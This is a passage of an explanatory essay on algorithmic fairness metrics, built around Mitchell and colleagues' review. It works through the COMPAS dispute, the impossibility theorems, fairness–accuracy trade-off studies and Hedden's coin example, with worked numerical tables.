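# Can fairness metrics show when better prediction is not enough? Mitchell and colleagues' review of algorithmic fairness and the evidence since

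## What did Mitchell and colleagues claim, and what is a fairness metric?

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision system treats different groups, such as Black and white defendants, or women and men who apply for credit. Psychologists who studied school and job tests worked on the idea from the 1960s. Interest returned in the 2010s, when banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies were acting on statistical predictions about individuals, and critics found that the errors of some of those predictions fell more heavily on some groups than on others. Researchers responded with many definitions of fairness, several of them incompatible. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) put the definitions into one notation and concluded that, at best, the metrics can show when changing the predictions will not be enough and somebody has to change the world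 they describe.

### From a score to a decision

When the police arrest a man, a judge must decide whether he goes home until his trial, and on what terms. In some American counties, the judge sees scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an actuarial tool. It uses nine factors to estimate his chances of missing a court date, of being arrested again, and of being arrested for a violent crime, according to *How It Works*, a guide from APPR, the initiative that supports the tool's users.

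Local officials then attach consequences to the scores. The *Sample Release Matrix* of the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department is a grid of two six-point scales, one for failure to appear in court and one for new arrest. A defendant who scores 4 on both is 73 percent likely to appear in court and 68 percent likely to stay free of arrest, and is assigned release level 1. If the new-arrest score were 6, the chance of staying free of arrest would be 47 percent and the release level would be 3. In the City of New Orleans's scheme, level I means release without supervision, level II adds administrative supervision, level III adds standard supervision, and a flag for violent activity moves a defendant up one level.

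In the simpler loan case, a woman applies for credit, and a model uses her income and credit history to estimate a 0.83 probability that she will repay. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, lending makes money on average only when p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4, or p > 0.8. The bank therefore approves her loan but rejects an applicant at 0.78.

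Mitchell and colleagues write both cases with the same five letters. A is the person's group. V is the covariates, everything the decision-maker knows about the person at the time, which may include A. Y is the outcome, which is not yet known when the decision is made. It is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. S is the score, the model's estimate of P(Y = 1 | V), the probability that Y is 1 given V. D is the decision, 1 for granting the loan and 0 for refusing it. A decision is prediction-based if D depends on V only through S, most often through a cut-off, with D = 1 whenever S is at least some threshold c.

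The score is a property of the chosen covariates more than of the person. If the bank adds a variable to V, two applicants can swap places in the ranking even though neither has changed. For this reason, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2019), the review's preprint, advises against the common habit of calling P(Y = 1 | V) an individual's "true risk".

### The confusion matrix and what can be read from it

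Most fairness metrics are calculated from a table of decisions against outcomes, known as a confusion matrix. Here is one with invented counts for 1,000 loan applicants from a single group. The counts include whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no real bank knows.

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan granted (D = 1) | 450 true positives | 50 false positives | 500 |
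| Loan refused (D = 0) | 150 false negatives | 350 true negatives | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The columns give the error rates. Of the 600 people who would repay, 450 got a loan, so the true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is 75 percent and the false negative rate is 25 percent. Of the 400 who would default, 50 got a loan, so the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is 12.5 percent.

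The rows instead show how reliable each decision is as a forecast. Of the 500 borrowers, 450 repay, so the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1), is 90 percent and the false discovery rate, P(Y = 0 | D = 1), is 10 percent. (The false discovery rate's condition is misprinted as D = 0 in the published review's diagram of the matrix but is correct in the preprint.) Of the 500 applicants refused, 150 would have repaid, so the false omission rate, P(Y = 1 | D = 0), is 30 percent. The totals give a base rate of 60 percent, an approval rate of 50 percent, and an accuracy of 80 percent, since 800 of the 1,000 decisions matched the outcome.

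These measures become fairness metrics only when we compare them between two groups. If the true positive rate in the other group is 60 percent, the gap of 15 percentage points is a fairness metric, and the requirement that the gap be zero is a fairness criterion.

Whom each type of error harms depends on how the outcome (Y) and the decision (D) are coded. In the pretrial case, Y = 1 means a new arrest and D = 1 means detention, so a false positive is a person in jail who would not have been arrested again. In lending, a false positive is a loan that is not repaid. The bank bears most of the loss, though the borrower's credit record may also suffer.

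### Three families of criteria, and whose side each one takes

**Separation** requires that people with the same outcome get each decision at the same rate, whatever their group. That is, P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) must be the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. This is equivalent to having equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal true positive rates alone are called "equal opportunity". For a score rather than a yes-or-no decision, separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in each group. A weaker version, called balance for the positive or the negative class, requires only the same average score. Mitchell and colleagues associate separation with the people being judged. A defendant who would not have been arrested again cares whether he is as likely to go free as an equally harmless defendant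 from another group, and has little interest in what share of detainees were dangerous.

A loan officer sees the score but not the outcome Y when deciding, and wants the score to mean the same thing for every applicant. **Sufficiency** requires that people with the same decision or score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. For decisions, that means equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates. For scores, the usual form is calibration within groups, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, so that among applicants with a score of 0.8, 80 percent repay in each group. Calibration implies sufficiency of the score, and a modeller can turn any score that satisfies sufficiency into a calibrated one by relabelling its values. Calibration does not guarantee equal positive predictive values once a lender applies a threshold, because one group's approved applicants may cluster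 just above the cut-off while another's score far above it.

Calibration is also fairly easy to achieve. A developer with enough representative, well-measured data and a flexible model tends to get it without trying to be fair. A perfectly calibrated model can even treat all members of a group alike, as it would if a bank gave every applicant their group's base rate as a score.

The New Jersey Judiciary, whose courts use the PSA, provides figures for the tool's violence flag. Averaged over several court years, more than 17 percent of flagged defendants later faced a new violent charge, compared with about 8 percent of those not flagged. The first figure is the flag's positive predictive value, and the second is its false omission rate. The flag is informative, but roughly five in six flagged defendants faced no such charge. Testing for sufficiency would require calculating both figures for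 each group.

**Demographic parity** ignores the outcome and requires that every group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. If half of one group's applicants get loans, so must half of the other's. This again takes the viewpoint of the people being judged, assuming that they prefer one decision whatever they would have gone on to do, as nearly anyone prefers release to jail. Outsiders also have a practical reason to like it, because detention rates are public and error rates are not, since nobody observes what a detained person would have done if released. And someone who believes that the recorded outcomes are distorted, or that the link between group and outcome is unjust even where the record is right, will not want a criterion that takes Y at face value.

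Separation, sufficiency and demographic parity generally conflict when base rates differ between groups. That is why the newsroom ProPublica and the developer of the criminal risk tool COMPAS could reach opposite conclusions about the tool's fairness from the same data in 2016.

### The rest of the catalogue

The criterion that many economists and engineers would start from involves no group comparison at all. Single-threshold fairness means that everyone with the same score gets the same decision, with one cut-off c for all. Write g for the value the decision-maker puts on each cell of the confusion matrix; the best cut-off is then

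c = (g_TN − g_FP) / (g_TP + g_TN − g_FP − g_FN).

If a repaid loan is worth 1, a default −4 and either kind of refusal 0, then c is 4/5, which matches the bank's threshold above. If the scores are close to the true conditional probabilities, this rule also yields the highest total utility within each group, which is some reason to call it fair. In their conference talk *Prediction-based decisions & fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2019) questioned that reasoning because the highest total available to a disadvantaged group may still be low, and because decisions about one group may also affect another.

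Some other metrics compare groups on overall performance. The simplest is equal accuracy. Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, which is 3 to 1 in the loan table. AUC parity compares the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Evaluators of pretrial tools make similar comparisons. In *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a South Dakota study by Policy Research Associates, the scores for missed court appearances and new arrests both predicted better for white people than for Native American people. The missed-court scores also had poor validity overall, which parity would not have fixed, because a tool that predicts equally badly for every group still satisfies parity.

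Other definitions need information that the table doesn't contain. Conditional demographic parity compares decision rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect. Unawareness requires the same decision for people whose covariates other than A are identical. Metric fairness, also called individual fairness, generalises this. It requires a measure of how similar any two people are, which is hard to find, and uses that measure to limit how much their decisions may differ.

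Causal definitions of fairness depend on what would have happened if a person's group had been different. Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same. Weaker versions let group membership affect the decision through routes the user considers legitimate, such as education in hiring. Statisticians disagree about whether "if this applicant had been white" describes anything definite enough to estimate. In their talk, Mitchell and colleagues suggested that causal reasoning may be more useful for designing interventions than for defining fairness, a view the review later moved toward.

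### How a policy question becomes a prediction problem

Everything so far assumes that someone has already decided what to predict, about whom, and for what purpose. Much of Mitchell and colleagues' review is about these earlier decisions. They argue that any of them can make a system unjust, even if its confusion matrix shows the same rates for every group.

The first choice is the goal. A court may want fewer people in jail without more crime, and a bank wants profit. People affected by a system may want something else, and more data will not resolve the disagreement. Anyone who rejects the goal has no reason to accept a model that serves it well, whatever parities between groups the model satisfies. To optimise, the designer must also assume that a single number can express progress towards the goal.

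A fairness metric also depends on the population being scored. A pretrial tool scores people whom the police have arrested, and a lending model scores people who applied. If officers stop members of one group more readily, a tool can treat all arrestees even-handedly and still pass on the unfairness in who was arrested. Someone must also choose which groups to compare. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women could lose discrimination suits because courts considered sex and race separately. A metric computed for one attribute at a time can likewise miss unfairness to Black women.

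The decision space is the set of actions open to the decision-maker, and the technical literature usually reduces it to two: detain or release, lend or refuse. Mitchell and colleagues list omitted options, such as text reminders of court dates, money for transport, childcare, drug counselling, and longer loans at lower interest. Places that already use a prediction tool still choose which actions to allow. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells counties to leave both detention recommendations and money bail out of the release matrix, but acknowledges that many sites use a matrix with financial conditions. Two counties could therefore use the same model, with the same error rates, and treat the people it scores quite differently. A fairness metric can show that a court imposes detention evenly, but not whether detention should be an option.

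The choice of outcome further narrows what a model considers. A judge may care about a defendant's children or job, while the model predicts arrest and missed court dates. It usually predicts these under only one of the two possible decisions, and the designers assume what would happen under the other. The preprint gives the example of two families whom a child welfare agency might enrol in a support programme. Maltreatment will occur in the first family with or without the programme, but the programme would prevent it in the second. A model that predicts whether maltreatment would occur without the programme gives both families the same high score, though only the second would benefit from enrolling. Designers of pretrial tools similarly assume that detention prevents crime, but some studies have found that imprisonment makes later crime more likely.

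Last come the data, which may misdescribe the world or may describe an unjust world accurately. Those are separate problems with separate remedies.

Once these choices are in place, the usual measures of performance add three assumptions about how to judge the decisions:

- *Separately*: the value of the whole system is the sum of the values of individual decisions, and a decision about one person does not affect another's outcome, although a refused loan may well leave a relative unable to repay hers.
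- *Symmetrically*: the same error does the same harm to everyone, so that refusing a loan for a degree counts the same as refusing one of similar size for a holiday home.
- *Simultaneously*: all decisions fall in one batch, which leaves no room for people to change their behaviour in response to earlier ones.

Whether the single threshold is optimal depends on all three. The relevance of many fairness metrics also depends on them, though less obviously, because an error rate counts every false positive equally, regardless of who suffers it and what happens afterwards.

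### The claim itself

In early 2018, the statistician Shira Mitchell and Jackie Shadlen published a web essay on quantitative fairness. StatsChat's blog post *Quantifying fairness* (2018) highlighted its warning that differences over fairness are "in principle unresolvable without trade-offs". Later that year, Mitchell released a preprint with Eric Potash, Solon Barocas, Alexander D'Amour and Kristian Lum. They ended the July 2019 version by saying that neither maximising a utility function nor satisfying a fairness constraint guarantees any social goal. They added the sentence that begins "At best" in the April 2020 revision. The *Annual Review of Statistics and Its Application* published the final text online that November and in its 2021 volume.

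In the published conclusion the sentence follows a point about human judgement. Judges and loan officers predict too, so the trade-offs between kinds of fairness would remain if every model disappeared. What the metrics can do instead, Mitchell and colleagues write, is illustrate when changes to prediction-based decisions cannot achieve different outcomes, and "when interventions are necessary to bring about a different world". Together with the sentences around it, this makes four claims, which can stand or fall independently:

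1. Metrics reveal trade-offs. This is partly mathematics and partly a question of size, since a conflict that is real on paper may be negligible in a given court or bank.
2. Metrics show when changing the decision rule is insufficient.
3. Seeing this can spur people to consider options beyond prediction. Here the claim is about how people and institutions behave, and no theorem will settle it.
4. Formal work forces its users to state their assumptions, including which conditions they are treating as fixed background.

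The most important claim is that fairness metrics can illustrate when better prediction is not enough, but a metric alone cannot establish this. A gap of 15 points in true positive rates could arise because the world has to change, because the modeller was careless, or because the model leaves out a variable that predicts well for the second group. To conclude from the gap that no decision rule will do, someone has to say which outcome they want and then show that other thresholds, covariates and models fail to produce it. This may be why Mitchell and colleagues wrote "illustrate" rather than "prove".

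"At best" is also a qualifier. It limits what the metrics can contribute and doesn't guarantee that they will contribute that much. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the metrics can also do harm. Green and Hu had argued in *The Myth in the Methodology* that a field wedded to statistical definitions of fairness was ill-suited to the political and ethical questions its systems raise. Mitchell and colleagues agree with such critics that quantitative notions can keep attention on adjusting a decision procedure and away from the conditions that sustain inequality. They reply that the same formality can expose those conditions to debate. They offer an argument and a hope about which effect is stronger in practice, but no evidence.

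## Which trade-offs do the metrics reveal, and how large are they?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper behind the newsroom's May 2016 article, describes how reporters took two years of the county's scores and matched defendants to later court and jail records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found errors in just under 4 percent. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, unless it was for something like a traffic ticket. They treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

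These are the results for the two largest groups. The base rates and false omission rates follow from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

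ProPublica based its case on COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated nearly half of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied in July 2016 that the right test was the predictive value. By ProPublica's own counts, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants labeled higher risk were arrested again. The rates were even closer among defendants with the same score. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found that 61 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

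Both sides' calculations were correct. ProPublica had shown that COMPAS fails separation by a wide margin, and Northpointe had shown that it comes close to sufficiency. It falls slightly short of sufficiency on the two-way label because a low-risk rating was less reliable for Black defendants. Among defendants rated low-risk, 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 29 percent of white defendants.

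Raising the threshold for "higher risk", which some critics said ProPublica had set too low, does not remove the racial disparity. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a more serious problem. The newsroom had mistakenly kept too many recidivists in its two-year data, which raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. This error inflates the base rates and positive predictive values in the table. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a share of people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

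### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will have a new arrest. The tool correctly flags TPR × p × N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. A share PPV of all its flags are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

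FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This holds for any confusion matrix with at least one correct flag and at least one person who has no new arrest. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only p/(1 − p), the odds of a new arrest, can still differ, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

In an invented example with 1,000 defendants from each of two districts, North and South, the tool has a PPV and a TPR of 60 percent in both districts.

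| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged, new arrest | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 300 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, but a person from North who is not later arrested is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person from the other district. Suppose the court wants to lower North's false positive rate to 10 percent as well, and the base rate there stays at 50 percent. If PPV stays at 60 percent, North's TPR would have to fall to 15 percent, and the tool would miss 425 of the 500 people who go on to be arrested. If the TPR stays the same instead, North's PPV would have to rise to 86 percent. That would require a much better predictor for North, and a flag would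 then be more reliable there than in the other district.

If North's base rate falls to 20 percent while PPV and TPR stay the same, its column becomes identical to South's. The false positive rate is then 10 percent in both districts, and the gap closes without making the tool worse for either. This is the simplest case of the interventions Mitchell and colleagues describe, which bring about a different world.

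That result depends on PPV and TPR staying the same, though. If the tool instead kept its old error rates in North, it would still flag 60 percent of future arrestees and 40 percent of everyone else. With a base rate of 20 percent, it would flag 120 people correctly and 320 wrongly, for a PPV of 27 percent. North and South would then differ in both PPV and false positive rate. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both criteria at once, but someone would still have to refit the model to do so.

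Better prediction also narrows the gap. If PPV and TPR were both 90 percent, the false positive rates at the original base rates would be 10 percent in North and 2.5 percent in South, a difference of 7.5 points instead of 30. Whether the world has to change therefore depends partly on how much prediction can still improve. In Broward County, there seems to be little room for improvement. When ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the COMPAS risk category ranked them correctly about 64 percent of the time. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own model of violent reoffending from the available data, and it ranked defendants correctly 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS's violence score.

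The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If Black defendants had the white base rate but kept their own PPV and TPR, their false positive rate would fall from 45 to about 27 percent, close to the 23 percent for white defendants. The calculation holds the false negative rates fixed at 28 percent for Black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. In a real court these rates would probably change too, because a group with fewer high-risk people has fewer scores above any cut-off.

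### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A scoring rule can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class at the same time only if the groups have equal base rates or every person's outcome can be predicted with certainty.

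The proof is short. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Within each group,

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

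The odds from Chouldechova's formula also appear here. If the groups have different odds, the same x and y satisfy both equations only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the groups have the same odds, the two equations are identical, and many values of x and y satisfy them.

When groups have equal base rates, a court could always meet all three conditions by giving every defendant the same score, but that score wouldn't help the judge tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Whether a more informative score could also meet the conditions depends on how risk is spread within each group.

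Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria for similar reasons. In a calibrated system, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. In a group with base rate p, the share of people a tool flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, as separation requires, but different base rates, these shares can be equal only if TPR equals FPR. The tool then flags future arrestees no more often than other people. Mitchell and colleagues credit the general versions of these results to the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

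These proofs apply to human decisions as well as to algorithms. A judge's decisions to detain or release defendants can be tabulated in a confusion matrix, and Chouldechova's formula applies to it. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers any method of sorting people by what is known about them, including partly random methods, so it also covers a judge's hunches. The theorem limits what a judge can achieve, but her decisions could easily violate all three conditions at once. They are also harder to check than an algorithm's, because a judge doesn't usually write down a probability.

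### From the theorem to an intervention

It is tempting to go straight from "no prediction can satisfy both criteria" to "change the conditions that make the base rates differ". Written out in full, the argument needs more steps:

1. The groups' base rates differ, and nobody can predict the outcome anywhere near perfectly.
2. So no model, cut-off or human judge can satisfy both calibration and the balance conditions.
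3. The institution ought to satisfy both, or at least the gap that remains is bad enough to call for a remedy.
4. So changing the predictions will not be enough.
5. Some other change, such as bringing the base rates together, is feasible, permissible and worth its cost.
6. So the institution, or somebody, should make that change.

The first step is an observation and the second is mathematics. The third is a moral premise that does not follow from any theorem, and the fifth mixes facts about the world with further value judgements. Someone who thinks that fairness requires only calibration will reject step 3. For them, the theorem explains why COMPAS has unequal error rates but gives no reason to change them. The argument therefore depends on whether unequal error rates are unjust, and philosophers disagree about that.

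An example from Kleinberg and colleagues shows how much the moral premise matters. Suppose that more women than men carry a disease. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier will then violate one of the three conditions. The mathematics is the same as for COMPAS, yet hardly anyone would conclude that society must equalise the carrier rates of men and women to make the test fair. Doctors would want fewer carriers of either sex even if the rates were already equal. If the COMPAS case feels different, it is because of beliefs about why arrest rates differ by race and who is responsible.

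It also matters morally which base rate changes. In the invented example, raising South's base rate from 20 to 50 percent would close the gap just as well as lowering North's. Both districts would have a false positive rate of 40 percent, but 300 more people in South would be arrested. A fairness metric that compares only the districts' error rates cannot distinguish this outcome from the better one, in which North's base rate falls.

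A further difficulty with step 5 is that equal base rates do not guarantee equal error rates if the decision-maker uses one cut-off for everybody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high-risk end. With a single cut-off, that population had a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate. An intervention that equalised average risk could therefore leave much of the original complaint in place.

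Besides changing base rates, an institution can also reduce the harm its decisions cause. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the theorem looks like a dead end only to people who consider just the moment of decision. He proposes reducing both the social disparities that feed into decisions and the harm to people whom the decisions go against. A simple calculation in Chouldechova's paper supports the second proposal. Suppose that a court imposes a fixed extra penalty on everyone it rates as high risk. Harmless Black defendants then receive a larger extra penalty, on average, than harmless white ones, and the difference equals the fixed penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's gap of 21 points, the difference would be a little over 6 days if the penalty were 30 extra days in jail, and about 1 day if it were 5.

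That would help the people concerned without changing the false positive rates. Mitchell and colleagues' claim therefore holds here, with a qualification. The theorem can show that adjusting predictions won't satisfy two particular criteria together, but it doesn't show that the base rates are what needs fixing, and the cheapest remedy may not show up in the metrics.

### How close can a system get to satisfying several criteria?

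The theorems so far rule out exact equality. In practice, nobody has exact equality, and a court might accept error rates and predictive values that differ between groups by no more than a few percentage points.

Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this and proved an approximate version. If a scoring rule nearly satisfies all three conditions, then either the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction must be nearly perfect. For a tolerance of 1 percent, however, their proof permits base rates that differ by about 10 percentage points, so the approximate theorem, as proved, rules out little when base rates differ only slightly. A scoring rule within that tolerance may still not exist for every such case, because the proof isn't designed to give the tightest possible limit.

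The formula for false positive rates gives a better sense of scale. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, as in Broward County, if both groups had a PPV of 62 percent and a TPR of 62 percent, their false positive rates would be about 40 and 24 percent. If instead the higher-base-rate group had a PPV of 65 percent and a TPR of 60 percent, and the other group had a PPV of 60 percent and a TPR of 65 percent, the false positive rates would be 34 and 28 percent. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 16 points to 6, but PPV and TPR would each differ by 5 points between the groups. These figures are possible given the base rates, though whether any model could reach them in Broward is an empirical question. The difference in base rates makes some gap unavoidable, but the one that ProPublica measured was larger than it had to be.

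Bell and colleagues (2023) made this argument systematically in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They showed analytically that once small deviations are allowed, many models can satisfy criteria that are incompatible when they must hold exactly, and they found such models in experiments on five real datasets. So for most policy purposes, the impossibility results seem to me a serious obstacle when base rates are far apart and prediction is poor, but a minor one when base rates are close.

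### What does fairness cost in safety or accuracy?

A second kind of trade-off is between a fairness criterion and the institution's other goals, such as public safety. When the scores are accurate, a single threshold gives the best total result, so adding a fairness constraint cannot improve that result and may worsen it. The theory does not determine how large the loss would be.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the trade-off between satisfying fairness criteria and preventing violent crime in Broward County. Using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants, they trained a model, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every decision rule they compared had to detain 30 percent of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. For each fairness criterion, they looked for the thresholds that prevented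 the most violent crime and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Criterion | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a downside, because it detained 40 percent of Black defendants compared with 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32 percent of those who were Black and 14 percent of those who were white.

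A court needs a different risk threshold for each race to satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates with the smallest loss of public safety. It would then sometimes release a Black defendant and detain a white one with the same estimated risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding standard of review, to such a rule, so it may not be legal.

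Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. They aimed for equal true positive rates, which meant that a programme would reach the same share of those in need in every group. After the model had produced its scores, they adjusted how many people each programme selected from each group. Disparities fell substantially, and the share of selected people who needed help hardly changed.

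Part of the explanation is that small adjustments lose few correct selections. If a programme replaces someone with a score of 0.52 by someone with a score of 0.50, it makes 0.02 fewer correct selections on average. The loss per swap grows as the groups' thresholds move apart. Broward's groups had very different distributions of risk, so equalising their detention rates took many swaps, some between people with quite different scores.

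The two studies also report different quantities. In the Broward study, equalizing false positive rates meant releasing 14 percent of the detainees, or about 4 percent of all defendants, and detaining other people in their place. If those released were 10 percentage points more likely to commit a violent crime than those who replaced them, overall accuracy would fall by less than 1 percentage point. The same policy could seem negligible when measured by accuracy and large when measured as a 7 percent increase in violent crime, so a loss of accuracy means little until someone translates it into the harms people care about.

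More recent evidence is mixed. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one standard method, which adjusts thresholds by group, to eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to farm loans. Accuracy costs were available for five of them:

- For the COMPAS data and for census data on income, demographic parity cost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and one COMPAS model became slightly more accurate.
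- For health care data, the cost was between 7 and 13 points.
- For data on law students, three models each removed about 96 percent of the gap in positive predictions, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15 and 16.

The law-school result counts against a general rate of trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because the same gain in fairness on the same data came with very different losses of accuracy. Narla's original models also used a default cut-off, while the adjusted ones used cut-offs chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from the change of objective and would have appeared without any fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges this, and also that two of the eight evaluations use the same law-school data.

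The method also didn't always reduce the gap in positive predictions. When the original gap was above 20 points, the method reduced it in 9 of 14 cases, or 13 of 14 after Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. When the original gap was below 5 points, the method widened it in 3 of 4 cases.

One of the lending results shows that a model can reach parity by predicting default too often in every income group. Before the adjustment, a model of consumer loans flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. It predicted default for under 4 percent of borrowers, while the true figure in the data was 20 percent. After the adjustment, the ratio was close to 1, but only because the model predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every quarter. A lender that acted on these predictions would treat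 rich and poor applicants alike, but would reject far too many of both.

### Is the cost real if the data are wrong?

All these studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are skewed against one group, a model scores higher for reproducing the skew than for departing from it to be fairer. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from making models fairer may therefore not be real.

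For example, suppose instead that 400 of 1,000 people in each district commit an offence, but the police catch 300 of them in North and only 200 in South. A rule that flags exactly those 500 people makes no errors when judged by who was caught, but it misses 300 offenders and classifies 85 percent of the 2,000 people correctly.

Now suppose that the court wants equal flagging rates and flags another 100 people in South. None of them has a recorded arrest, so measured accuracy falls to 95 percent, an apparent cost of 5 points. What happens to true accuracy depends on who the 100 people are:

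- If all of them are offenders whom the police missed, it rises from 85 to 90 percent.
- If none of them has committed an offence, it falls to 80 percent.
- If the court picks them at random from the people in South without an arrest, about 25 are offenders and it falls to 82.5 percent.

The recorded data look the same in all three cases, so the argument gives a good reason to distrust a measured trade-off. But it doesn't show that there is no real trade-off or that parity would improve accuracy. To show that, the court would need outside evidence of how the records are skewed and a model that can identify the people the records miss.

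The argument is stronger for some outcomes than for others. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can easily distort arrest data for minor offences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose violent crime, where they think the problem is smaller. They cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp, which found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence was in line with victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. This makes the estimate by Corbett-Davies and colleagues of 7 to 9 percent more violent crime harder to dismiss than a similar estimate based on all arrests would be. The same doubt applies to the studies that found negligible trade-offs, because they also relied on recorded outcomes.

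## Does a gap between groups show that something is unfair?

A gap between groups on a fairness metric is a reason for reform only if the gap is wrong in itself or a sign of something wrong. If false positive rates can differ when nobody has done anything objectionable, the difference alone does not justify changing a court, let alone a society. Philosophers and statisticians have constructed cases in which the rates differ and nobody seems to have done anything objectionable.

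### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who are each given a random weighted coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the person's score and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method is expected to do better.

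Suppose that the draw turns out as follows and that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| Room | Number of coins | Score | Prediction | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 8 | 0.125 | tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | tails | 4 | 6 |

The base rate in each room is 10 heads out of 20, so no impossibility theorem makes a gap unavoidable. The predictor's results still differ between the rooms.

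| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

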